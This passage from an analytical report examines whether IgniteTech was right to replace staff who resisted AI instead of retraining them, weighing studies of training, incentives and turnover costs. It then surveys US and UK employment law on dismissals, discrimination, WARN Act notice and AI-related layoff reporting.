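The timing partly supports Vaughan's case. IgniteTech launched its first two products by the end of 2024, before coding agents were much use on large programs, so the new staff built them with much weaker tools. But an email product built on a language model gets its most difficult part, the writing, from the company that made the model, and small start-ups were launching such products at the time. The launches show that the new staff were capable, but not whether the old staff could have done the same if Vaughan had asked them to.

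Lower pay is another possible explanation, at least for the profits. According to a summary on IgniteTech's website, Vaughan told the technology site Spiceworks that AI lets entry-level workers do higher-level tasks, and that new hires at IgniteTech had done so. If the company replaced experienced engineers with juniors, its wage bill may have fallen. Vaughan could fairly call that a benefit of AI if the juniors did the work equally well, but it would not show that the people who left had been unable to learn.

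### What it would take to credit the replacement

IgniteTech's 2022 margin would be the most useful missing figure. If it was already 70%, the programme could have added only about five percentage points. If it was 40%, the margin rose sharply in 2023 or 2024, and it would then matter whether revenue had grown or costs had fallen. The revenue figures would have to exclude acquisitions, because buying another company also increases revenue.

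Customer retention would show whether the profits are likely to last. Costs fall as soon as staff leave, but long contracts delay the loss of customers, as with Khoros. Suppose every customer has a three-year contract and a third of the contracts end each year. If 20% of customers decline to renew, a company with revenue of 100 loses about 7 in the first year and 20 after three years. The first year's profit margin would miss most of that loss. ChapterTwelveCapital made the same point about Optiva, where customers' decisions to leave could take years to appear in the results.

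Redknee (2017) set out ESW's playbook in March of that year and said the long-term health of the business depended on most existing customers, measured by revenue, getting a positive return from the relationship. IgniteTech's renewal rates from 2022 to 2026 would therefore be a fair test by ESW's own standard. The 2025 and 2026 rates would matter most, because most contracts from before the replacement would have come up for renewal by then.

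Even good figures on all of these would not separate the effect of the new staff from that of the new tools. That would require a comparison with a similar company that adopted the same tools but kept its staff. Suppose both companies completed 10 product improvements a month in 2022, and by 2025 IgniteTech completed 25 and the other company 20. The difference of 5 a month would suggest how much replacing the staff had added.

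| | 2022 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IgniteTech (new staff, new tools) | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Similar company (same staff, new tools) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Difference | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In this invented case, Vaughan could credit the replacement with 5 of the 15 extra improvements, and the other 10 would have come anyway. If the similar company also reached 25, the replacement would have added nothing to the pace of work. The comparison would be imperfect, because the two companies might have different products or managers who used AI more or less well.

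GFI Software could serve as a comparison if it kept a larger share of its staff in 2023 than IgniteTech did. Vaughan runs both companies, and both sell business software, though GFI's customers are smaller. He has the figures for both and could publish them.

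## Retraining compared with replacement

"Changing minds was harder than adding skills," Vaughan told Lichtenberg about the period when IgniteTech replaced most of its staff. By June 2026 he was making a more general claim, that no amount of training will help a team that does not believe in the mission. If he is right, an employer can do little about staff who have not taken up AI, and should look for people who have.

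A company's performance can improve because its existing staff learned to work differently (a training effect) or because the company changed who works there (a selection effect). An employer that replaces staff before training them relies entirely on selection. Most employers that introduce a new way of working get some of both effects, but few keep records good enough to distinguish them.

### The two effects at Safelite

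In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), the economist Edward Lazear measured both effects at Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. Safelite paid its installers by the hour until January 1994. Over the next year and a half it moved them to piece rates, which averaged $20 per piece of glass fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. The company's computers recorded how much each person fitted, so Lazear could follow 3,707 installers over 19 months, most of them under both systems.

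After adjusting for seasonal and year-to-year changes, Lazear found that output per installer rose by 36%. When he compared each installer only with their own earlier output, the gain was 20%, which a change of staff can't explain. The other 16 percentage points came mostly from changes in who worked there, although the order in which Safelite moved people to the new system may have contributed.

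Later summaries give slightly different totals. Ryan's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing* repeats the 44% from the published version of the study, and the teaching slides in MIT Sloan's *Safelight Autoglass* round it to 40%. Both attribute about half of the gain to the same workers producing more. Much of the difference probably arises because Lazear estimated the change in logarithms, where 0.36 equals a rise of 43%.

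Selection at Safelite was gradual. About 3.5% of installers left in an average month. Piece rates raised that by 0.7 percentage points, and less productive installers were more likely to leave. At 3.5% a month, a company with 100 installers has about 42 departures a year, so Safelite could change much of its workforce through ordinary hiring. Lazear thought its managers might also have become less patient with installers who repeatedly earned only the guaranteed wage.

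Under piece rates, installers hired after the change fitted an average of 3.00 pieces a day, compared with 3.17 for those hired earlier. Lazear concluded that the newcomers were probably more able but less experienced. The gain from piece rates also grew from 29% when installers changed over to 55% a year later, so a manager who judged them in the first month would have missed much of the improvement. Part of that increase may reflect weaker installers leaving.

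Safelite is an imperfect guide to IgniteTech because its installers did not have to learn a new tool, and the 20% is strictly an incentive effect. But the installers did not have to believe in piece rates to respond to them. They worked faster because it paid more, and a typical installer's pay rose by nearly 10%. The incentives Vaughan has described at IgniteTech were a one-off prize and the threat of dismissal, with no lasting rise in pay for people who got more done with AI. Higher pay might have persuaded some of the employees whose minds he found so hard to change.

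### Training and encouragement

The largest body of evidence on AI comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* and linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting and marketing. The table gives the economists' estimates for a typical worker.

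| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% | – |
| Provided training | 69% | – |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Encouragement alone was associated with higher AI use than training alone. This is a problem for Vaughan's claim, because encouragement doesn't teach skills and can only affect whether people want to use AI or feel free to. Many workers were presumably already willing and waiting for permission, in which case their minds didn't need much changing.

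The Danish records also help separate training from selection. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no unusual changes in the number or kind of people they hired and lost, even when they also provided training and a company chatbot. Their higher chatbot use therefore came mainly from existing staff. This is the closest comparison to Lazear's for AI, but it is weaker because employers were not assigned their policies at random. Keen workforces may have prompted their employers to encourage AI. Humlum and Vestergaard tried to rule out such explanations by comparing similar workers in the same occupation and allowing for differences between firms, and their results held.

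Vaughan could fairly reply that having used a chatbot once is a low standard. Even in the most supportive workplaces, only 28% of workers used one every day, and IgniteTech wanted AI to be part of everybody's job. The tools have improved a lot since 2024, so daily use would probably be higher now. The study also found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Staff who had taken up AI were not yet visibly more valuable to their employers, wherever they had learned to use it.

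A survey by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti, which HR Dive reported, found a similar gap. Of the employees with AI training, 93% used AI at work, compared with 57% of those without it. But people who already use AI are more likely to sign up for a course, so the 36-point difference must overstate the effect of training.

Randomised experiments avoid that problem. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no AI, some could choose to use a language model, and some had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. The training raised use of the model from 26% to 41% and grades by 0.27 points, roughly a third of a letter grade. Students who had the model without training did no better than those with no AI.

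Chen and Bao estimated that the ten-minute training helped mostly by persuading more students to try the model, and less by making its users better at it. In Vaughan's terms, the training changed some minds but added few skills. The estimate is uncertain, though, and if the groups were equal in size, the rise in use amounts to only about eight students. Most of the trained students still ignored the model, and the only consequence for them was a slightly lower grade.

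In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) ran an experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. How much the model helped depended on their skill with AI, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Anand and Idan therefore recommend short training. Their result also gives some support to IgniteTech's hiring method, since a candidate's record in other work may be a poor guide to how well they can use AI.

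Workers may also need to know where AI is useful in their own business. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard described an experiment with 515 start-ups, all of which received AI models, credit to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks than the rest. Start-up staff have usually chosen to work with new technology, so belief in AI can't explain much of the difference. IgniteTech's early self-study left its staff to find uses for AI themselves.

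All these results are averages, and Vaughan's claim is mainly about the people who do not respond to training. Hiring Lab (2025) found that between 16% and 40% of workers neither use AI nor feel they need training in it, a range that probably reflects differences between countries. These workers tend to be older, to do manual jobs and to be less engaged at work, so a software company probably has fewer of them. Many may never have had a reason to think about AI. According to Google and Ipsos' *The Path to AI Fluency* (2026), only 14% of American employees say they have been offered AI training.

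A trial now under way should show more directly how many of these people will change. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026), registered in May, is testing reminders and training on employees of a large company who have access to AI but have not made it part of their work.

### Mandates

IgniteTech made using AI a condition of employment rather than just encouraging it. No experiment has tested such a mandate by threatening randomly chosen groups of staff with dismissal, and few employers would agree to run one. The closest evidence is about milder requirements.

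*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a health system that introduced Scout, an AI tool for searching patients' records, with a required course. The course opened on May 1, and the tool became available throughout the system on July 9. Of the 8,306 account holders eligible for the launch, 2,671 (32%) had finished the course by August 6. Of those who finished, 78% had used the tool by then and 85% by September, typically within two days of completing the course.

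Those are high rates, but the people who finish a course promptly are likely to be the ones who want the tool, so the results can't separate what the course taught them from the interest they already had. Although the course was required, 68% of the staff hadn't finished it after three months. Doctors and nurses have urgent reasons to postpone training, and a manager who took that 68% for resisters would have been wrong about many of them.

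Telling people exactly how to use AI can backfire. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran for Microsoft with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Each pair of employees had half an hour to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half of the pairs used Microsoft's Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. These pairs finished far fewer documents, and the ones they did finish were worse.

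Poor logistics explain part of the failure. Among the 165 people in the prescribed group whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot together as instructed. The prescribed group also worked in the afternoon and the other group in the morning, so the prescribed group may have been more tired. In a second task, done alone, the afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" while the morning group had ordinary training in its features. The afternoon group's best documents were better than the morning group's best, but the AI model that graded them was sensitive to length, which makes the result less certain. The experiment is mainly a warning that managers can mistake compliance with a procedure for good use of AI.

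The Spanish bank BBVA encouraged employees to use AI without relying on mandates. *The Hidden Demand for AI Inside Your Company* (Alfaro, Cabrales and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank gave employees a secure version of ChatGPT and let keen staff, some of whom it calls "wizards", spread it. OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) reports 83% weekly use and three hours saved per employee per week. However, OpenAI sells ChatGPT, the bank made the time estimate itself, and the 83% may count only employees with a licence. Still, BBVA is an old company in a cautious industry, and it seems to have reached high use mostly with its existing staff.

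Some evidence supports a firmer approach. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries and found more AI use where employers encouraged it and managed their staff well. They scored management by whether firms reward performance, promote on merit and deal with underperformance. According to Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*, AI use was 9.6 percentage points higher for each standard deviation on that score, so a firm better managed than about five-sixths of the others would have roughly ten more AI users per hundred workers than an average firm.

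Dealing with underperformance sometimes means dismissing people, so Vaughan can claim some support from the survey. But the score also covers rewards and promotion, and the survey can't show that good management caused the higher use. Luis Garicano, who wrote the Silicon Continent article, compares AI to the computers that American police departments bought in the 1990s. In his earlier research, departments solved more crimes only if they also trained their commanders to use the data and held them accountable for results. The gain was 3.2 percentage points, and the departments did not need to replace most of their officers.

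### What replacing people costs

A company that replaces an employee pays for recruitment and often for severance, and gets less work done until the new person has learned the job. In *There Are Significant Business Costs to Replacing Employees* (2012), Heather Boushey and Sarah Jane Glynn reviewed 30 case studies and found that replacing an employee typically cost about a fifth of their annual salary, or $20,000 for an engineer on $100,000. For senior executives, it could cost more than two years' salary.

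Those case studies are about people who leave one at a time, when colleagues can cover the work and teach the newcomer. Mass replacement removes the colleagues too. Suppose three people understand part of a program. If each has a 10% chance of leaving in a year, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Replacing eight times as many people makes the company about 500 times as likely to lose everyone who understands that part.

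Studies of turnover and performance find a modest average harm that depends on why people leave. In *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (2013), Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw combined 110 independent samples and found a correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance, where −1 would mean that performance always fell in step with turnover. The correlation was −0.17 for layoffs but only −0.01 for individual dismissals, presumably because employers tend to dismiss weak performers. IgniteTech chose people individually, as in a dismissal, but on the scale of a very large layoff, and Vaughan has said that some of those it let go were model employees. Few organisations in such studies have turnover close to 80% in a year, so the averages probably understate the risk.

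Standard procedures can limit the damage from staff turnover. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman examined four years of data from a large American retail chain in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008). Higher turnover was generally associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but less so in stores that followed the chain's procedures closely. ESW Capital's centralised services may protect its companies in the same way.

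Writing software is harder to standardise than running a shop. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects* (Audris Mockus, 2010) found that, in a large software project, customers were more likely to report faults in code after people had recently left the organisation responsible for it. Coding agents have probably reduced this risk since then, though they can't recover knowledge that nobody wrote down.

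### A simple cost model

A rough calculation shows how large the benefits of AI must be to justify these costs. It compares two policies for a single post. The company either trains the employee and keeps them whatever happens, or replaces them with somebody chosen for their commitment to AI.

- p is the share of trained staff who adopt AI.
- q is the share of new hires who do.
- g is the gain from each person who adopts it.
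- t is the cost of training.
- r is the cost of hiring and severance.
- k is the value of the knowledge the company loses.

Retraining is worth pg − t on average, and replacement is worth qg − r − k. Replacement is therefore better when

(q − p)g > r + k − t

Suppose training costs $3,000, hiring and severance $12,000 and lost knowledge $10,000. The right-hand side is $19,000. If 95% of new hires and 50% of trained staff adopt AI, replacement raises the chance of adoption by 45 percentage points, so g must be more than $19,000 ÷ 0.45, or about $42,200. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from IgniteTech, though r and k together are close to Boushey and Glynn's figure of a fifth of salary for someone earning $100,000. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

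| Situation | p | q | k | g must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of trained staff adopt AI | 0.5 | 0.95 | $10,000 | $42,200 |
| Only a fifth of trained staff do | 0.2 | 0.95 | $10,000 | $25,300 |
| Some new hires disappoint | 0.5 | 0.8 | $10,000 | $63,300 |
| Staff know a complicated old product | 0.5 | 0.95 | $40,000 | $108,900 |

Vaughan's claim about minds amounts to saying that p is low, and if it is, the second row lends his argument some support. But the result depends just as much on k, so an employer could reasonably replace a reluctant marketer and keep an equally reluctant engineer who has spent 15 years on the same program.

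Whether g can reach such amounts depends on the job and on how long people stay. BBVA's three hours a week is 7.5% of a 40-hour week, or $7,500 a year for someone on $100,000, so reaching $42,200 would take more than five years. If a coding agent lets a programmer on the same salary do twice as much useful work, the gain is $100,000 a year and replacement pays for itself in about five months. In 2023 the smaller gain was more realistic for most jobs. By late 2026 some programmers may be near the larger one, so the case for replacing people who will never use AI has become stronger.

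### Training first or replacing first

An employer can also train everyone and then replace only those who do not adopt AI. This is roughly what IgniteTech says it did, and Vaughan now regrets it. Replacing staff first would have saved the cost of training, but the company would not have learned who would adapt, and would have paid to replace those employees too. The table applies the same invented costs to 100 employees.

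| | Replace everyone first | Train first; 50 adopt AI | Train first; 20 adopt AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| People replaced | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Replacement at $22,000 each | $2,200,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,760,000 |
| Total cost | $2,200,000 | $1,400,000 | $2,060,000 |
| AI users at the end | 95 | 97 or 98 | 96 |

Training first is cheaper in both cases, even when four-fifths of the staff fail to adapt. It costs $3,000 per person and saves $22,000 for each person who does not need replacing, so it pays for itself if more than about 14% of the staff (3,000 ÷ 22,000) adopt AI.

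IgniteTech's own programme was more expensive. AI Mondays and the tool allowance cost about $6,000 for an employee on $100,000, which raises the break-even point to 27%. The company kept just over 20% of its staff, so with hindsight Vaughan could argue that the training was a bad investment. However, IgniteTech did not pay the full $6,000 for those who left before AI Mondays began, and he could not have known in early 2023 how few people the company would keep.

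Vaughan's better argument is that while a company waits to see who adapts, it loses the gains that new people would have brought. If a year of waiting costs $10,000 per post, the cost of training first is $13,000 and the break-even point rises to 59%. Vaughan believed that AI threatened IgniteTech's existence, so he would have put the cost of delay higher still. But a high cost of delay is a reason to shorten the trial, for example to a month of proper teaching on real work, after which an employer would know much more than on the first day. The calculation also assumes that managers can tell who has adapted. If they often get it wrong, training first loses much of its advantage, because the company pays to train people and then dismisses some who had learned.

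### Unlearning, compulsion and reskilling

China Widener, the Deloitte vice chair, would not expect a month to be enough. She told Stoller that employees must unlearn, relearn and learn at the same time, giving up methods they may have used for 20 years. She compared this to asking people to forget everything they know about making spaghetti. Having to unlearn old methods would explain why experienced engineers were slower than others, whether or not they believed in AI.

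Widener also cited a Deloitte study in which executives spent 93% of their AI budgets on technology and 7% on helping the workforce adopt it. Deloitte sells advice on managing such changes, and the split doesn't show that spending a larger share on staff would produce better results, since software for thousands of people may cost more than teaching them. Vaughan answers that IgniteTech spent heavily on training and still met refusals. That is a fair objection to the idea that money alone will solve the problem, but a weaker one to Widener, because a company can spend generously on courses without giving people time to lose old habits.

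Her argument also raises a problem for replacement, because new hires bring habits of their own and AI changes quickly. Somebody hired in early 2024 for skill in writing chatbot prompts had to learn to supervise coding agents within about two years. If a company replaced its staff at each change, it would pay the $22,000 in the model every time. Vaughan presumably expects people who like AI to relearn more willingly. That is plausible, but the company would still depend on retraining.

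Joshua Wöhle of the training company Mindstone argues for teaching existing staff, but he told Lichtenberg that after training thousands of people he had concluded that "most people hate learning". One of his clients orders workers to spend every Friday on AI retraining and invites those who do not report on their work to leave. Lichtenberg wrote that Wöhle thinks it can be kinder to dismiss workers who resist AI. Wöhle's quoted words are milder. He said that because change is so fast, "it's the kinder thing to force people through it", which means making them learn and dismissing those who refuse.

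Wöhle has a commercial interest in compulsory training because his company provides it, but his position is still a coherent alternative to Vaughan's. The client asks for visible effort every week, so anyone willing to try can stay, and managers can fairly easily identify those who aren't. IgniteTech had a similar rule on AI Mondays but introduced it after removing many people. Both men think some people will have to go, and they disagree mainly about how many and when.

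Wöhle cites Ikea as an example of successful retraining. A spokesperson told Lichtenberg that the furniture retailer uses AI to automate tasks, not jobs, freeing people for more valuable work. The spokesperson's statement describes a policy and gives no results, but there is some evidence that Ikea has acted on it. Reuters reported in June 2023 that Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021 while a chatbot called Billie took over many routine enquiries. Ikea's staff learned new work because software was doing their old work, whereas IgniteTech wanted people to do their existing jobs with AI. That may meet more resistance because people can still do those jobs the old way.

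Wöhle contrasts Ikea with Klarna, the Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. Klarna disputes the usual account that it cut customer support staff in favour of AI and then had to rehire for the same roles. It told Lichtenberg that it had laid off no employees, because outside contractors provide its customer service. Its AI assistant reduced the work from the equivalent of about 3,000 full-time agents to 2,300, and later to 2,200. Klarna said the contractors had moved the first 700 agents to other clients, and that only two people had been rehired, for a pilot that combines skilled staff with AI.

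The two versions conflict less than they seem to. If the agents worked for other companies, Klarna can truthfully say that it laid off no employees, even though hundreds of people stopped answering its customers. Klarna claims that all of these people, as its contractors' staff, found other work. The story that Klarna retreated probably comes largely from its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who told Bloomberg in May 2025 that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service and that the company was recruiting people again. If the pilot rehired only two people, the retreat was very small. In either version, Klarna used software to reduce the number of agents it needed, so its experience is a poor test of whether people who resist AI can learn to use it.

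## What employment law allows

In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for refusing to use AI, and usually for being slow to learn it. A British employer may also dismiss someone for refusing, but it must follow a fair procedure, and it cannot normally call the dismissal a redundancy if it then hires someone else for the same work. Retraining matters more under EU and Chinese law. IgniteTech says its staff come from 130 countries, so no single country's law governed the replacement.

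### At-will employment and its limits

Employment in the United States is generally at will, which means either side may end it at any time, for any legal reason or none. Only Montana requires good cause by default, once a probationary period is over. According to *Can an Employee Request Exemptions From Using AI?*, a guide by the human-resources consultancy The AR Group, no federal law deals specifically with AI at work. Employers may therefore require staff to use AI tools if they follow existing laws on labour, privacy and discrimination.

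At-will employment also lets an employer dismiss someone for a mistaken reason. An engineer who correctly told IgniteTech in 2023 that ChatGPT could not handle its old code would have had no more legal protection from dismissal than one who was wrong.

A contract can limit an employer's power to dismiss staff. Some executives negotiate terms that restrict the grounds for dismissal, most union agreements require just cause, and courts in some states treat promises in a staff handbook as binding. A written promise to keep employees on until they had finished the AI training might have bound IgniteTech, but Vaughan's later remark that everyone got every chance to succeed would not.

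Age discrimination is probably the most obvious risk in a ranking like IgniteTech's. Federal law protects workers aged 40 and over. An employer can break it even with a neutral test if the test disadvantages older workers more and the employer cannot show that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Suppose a company has 100 employees over 40 and 100 under, and replaces 80% of them overall, 95 from the older group and 65 from the younger. A younger employee was seven times as likely to stay, so the company would have to justify its ranking. However, the Supreme Court held in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) that an employer who acts on years of service does not automatically discriminate by age. Engineers replaced after 15 years on the same code would therefore need more than their length of service to prove age discrimination.

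An employer that offers severance pay to a group of employees in return for giving up age-discrimination claims must allow everyone over 40 at least 45 days to decide. It must also give them the job titles and ages of the people it did and did not select for the offer. Some former IgniteTech employees may therefore have this information, though the company has published no ages.

Disability law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, such as providing a tool that works with a blind employee's screen reader. Employees can also have medical objections to AI that monitors them. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who says a healthcare company fired her for refusing software that photographed her about 160 times a day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus. These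 allegations concern monitoring rather than using AI, but Forbes reported similar webcam photographs at IgniteTech's sister company Crossover in 2018.

Scoring can also penalise people for being away. Meta employees claim that AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave, and that Meta used the scores to choose whom to lay off. A judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). IgniteTech's month-long contest counted posts, and its later ranking drew on recent chats. Anyone on medical or parental leave would have done badly in both unless the company made allowances.

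IgniteTech had ChatGPT rank its staff before people reviewed the results. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 947, signed on September 30, bars employers from dismissing or disciplining workers solely on the basis of an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The law came too late to protect IgniteTech's former staff. The company's approach could satisfy the corroboration rule if its reviewers checked the evidence, but not if they only approved ChatGPT's list.

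### Religious and collective objections

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. In June 2023, while IgniteTech was replacing staff, the Supreme Court made it harder for employers to refuse an accommodation, ruling in *Groff v. DeJoy* that they must show it would impose substantial increased costs on their business.

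Two workers have since won exemptions from using AI. David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, argued that AI would interfere with the critical thinking his humanist beliefs require, according to Yona (2026) in *A Win for the Human(ist)s*. The university agreed in September 2026 that he need not use AI personally, though he must still attend meetings and submit work on platforms that use it. Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist, had won an exemption in May on ethical and environmental grounds. Durman's case never reached a court, and the university's decision does not bind other employers. According to FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use*, a law firm's advice to employers, no appeals court has ruled directly on the question.

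The nearest precedent is a West Virginia case about a coal company's hand scanner, which an evangelical miner associated with the "mark of the beast". The miner's side won in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in 2017. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) puts the award at over half a million dollars. It also quotes Whittney Barth, who directs a centre on law and religion at Emory University, as saying that an engineer may be harder to accommodate than someone who uses AI only occasionally. That would have favoured IgniteTech, which wanted AI in every job. The objections Vaughan recalls were technical rather than religious.

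Employees who object together may also be protected by the National Labor Relations Act, which applies with or without a union. *AI and the Workplace*, by the law firm Stinson, warns that discussing concerns about workplace AI with colleagues may count as "concerted activity" under the Act. Engineers who complained jointly on Slack might therefore have had a claim if the company fired them for it. But employees who keep working while jointly refusing one part of the job generally lose the Act's protection. The Act also excludes managers, so it would not have helped Greg Coyle, the product chief who argued against the mandate at an executive meeting.

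### Contractors and staff abroad

Most of these protections cover employees only. A self-employed contractor usually has only the protections in the contract, such as a notice period, and a client can often end the arrangement without giving a reason. This matters because IgniteTech's group has long recruited remote contractors through Crossover. Vaughan has not said how many of the people IgniteTech replaced were contractors.

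On November 19, 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new test for whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. It depends mainly on how much control the employer has over the work and whether workers can make a profit or loss through their own initiative or investment. Actual practice counts for more than the wording of the contract, so calling someone a contractor does not settle the question. A programmer who is paid a fixed hourly rate and whose client takes screenshots to check on progress looks more like an employee on both points. But the rule takes effect only on January 22, 2027, and covers wages, family leave and farm work. Courts will keep using other tests for discrimination and layoff notices.

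American discrimination law generally protects US citizens who work abroad for American companies, but not foreigners who do. A Polish or Brazilian employee working in their own country would have to rely mainly on its laws, which may well be stronger.

### The WARN Act and remote staff

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act does not forbid layoffs, but it requires employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers, to give 60 days' written notice of large ones. The official rules, in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), define a mass layoff as a reduction in force in which at least 50 people, making up at least 33% of the staff at a single site, lose their jobs within 30 days. The 33% minimum does not apply if 500 or more lose their jobs. Smaller rounds within 90 days count together unless they have separate causes. An employer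 that breaks the rules may owe each person up to 60 days' pay and benefits, but employees have to sue for it because the Labor Department cannot enforce the Act.

An employer can replace most of its staff without reaching these thresholds. The table shows a hypothetical company with 300 US employees, all at one site, that replaces 240 of them in a year and refills every post.

| Timing of the 240 departures | Most departures in 90 days | Share of staff | Notice required |
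|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the year | About 60 | 20% | No |
| Three equal rounds, four months apart | 80 | 27% | No |
| Two equal rounds, six months apart | 120 | 40% | Yes |

IgniteTech removed people in three rounds, but their sizes are unknown.

Even the third case assumes that the dismissals count under the Act, which excludes people who resign, retire or lose their jobs "for cause". Outright refusal to follow an instruction would probably be cause. A low ranking is more doubtful, especially for the model employees Vaughan says he let go. An employer that refills all the jobs could also argue that there was no "reduction in force". This argument is easier to make under California's separate notice law, which defines a layoff as the loss of a job for lack of funds or work.

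Remote work makes the single site hard to identify. The rules assign people who travel for work, or who work outside the employer's regular sites, to the place they report to or receive work from. If that includes people working from home, IgniteTech's US staff might all belong to one office. Otherwise, each home may count as a site with one employee, and no site would reach 50.

Courts disagree on whether the provision lets remote workers count towards a central office. In *Dargon v. Xtend Healthcare*, a federal court in Tennessee ruled on March 31, 2026, that it covers only people who actually travel, and dismissed the claim of a call-centre supervisor who worked from home. McDermott's *A possible shift in the WARN winds?* (2026), a law firm's review of the case, lists other courts that have counted remote workers and says no appeals court has settled the matter since the pandemic. A bill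 in Congress, HR 5761, addresses the question. The Labor Department is considering a change that would assign remote staff to the office they report to, according to Troutman's *Avoiding Costly WARN Act Missteps in an Era of Economic Uncertainty* (2026).

IgniteTech is part of a larger group, and courts may treat a parent company and its subsidiary as one employer if they share owners, directors and personnel policies, or if the parent actually controls the subsidiary. A unit with fewer than 100 US employees might therefore still have to give notice.

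### The Khoros notice

The Khoros layoffs in 2025 are easier to assess because Khoros filed a notice. It told Texas on June 18 that it would lay off 116 employees in Austin, and LayoffTracker gives the effective date as August 19, which is 62 days later, two days more than the minimum. After a business is sold, the buyer is responsible for giving notice, so this was IgniteTech's duty.

Going by those dates, Khoros complied, but it is unclear when some employees' jobs ended. About four weeks after the purchase, Vaughan wrote that some had already "exited with full severance". If they had stopped work but stayed on the payroll until August 19, they received their full notice, because the rules count notice up to the last day of employment. If their employment ended around June 24, they had about six days' notice. Khoros might then owe them 54 more days' pay, or roughly $14,800 for someone on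 $100,000 a year. It could subtract any severance it had paid voluntarily and without conditions.

The law firm Strauss Borrelli said it was investigating whether Khoros had given the 116 employees enough notice. In *Khoros WARN Act Investigation*, the firm mentions the filing date but not the effective date, and invites former employees to get in touch. American class-action firms often look for clients this way, so the investigation is weak evidence of a violation. No lawsuit appears to have followed, although a private settlement could have gone unreported.

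The notice probably covers only some of the people who left. Vaughan described hundreds of conversations with employees around the world, but *Khoros Layoffs*, from a second database, WARN Firehose, shows filings only in Texas. The Act did not require Khoros to give notice at foreign sites, or at American sites where fewer than 50 people lost their jobs.

### Reporting layoffs related to AI

Three states have added AI to their layoff notices. The differences in their wording matter for a company like IgniteTech, which replaced its staff with other people rather than software.

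| State | Status in December 2026 | What employers must disclose | Replacing staff over AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In use since 2025 | Whether layoffs are related to AI | Possibly covered |
| Connecticut | In force since October 1, 2026 | Whether layoffs are related to the employer's use of AI or other technology | Probably covered |
| California | Takes effect in July 2027 | AI's role, if it wholly or substantially causes layoffs by replacing or automating jobs | Probably not covered |

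Connecticut's wording, as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, is broad enough to include people who lose their jobs because they don't use AI. California's Senate Bill 951 is narrower and, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, leaves the state's thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged.

Such rules have revealed little so far. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May that no employer in New York had cited AI in the first year. US employers attributed 54,694 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas cited in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Some of those employers presumably had staff in New York, so the lack of reports there is poor evidence that nobody there lost a job to AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer,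 told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A bill in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, but it has not become law.

### Refusal and redundancy in the United Kingdom

British employers need a fair reason to dismiss an employee who has completed a qualifying period of employment, which was two years in 2023 and is due to fall to six months in January 2027. Permitted reasons include misconduct, poor performance and redundancy, and an employer has to use the one that fits the facts.

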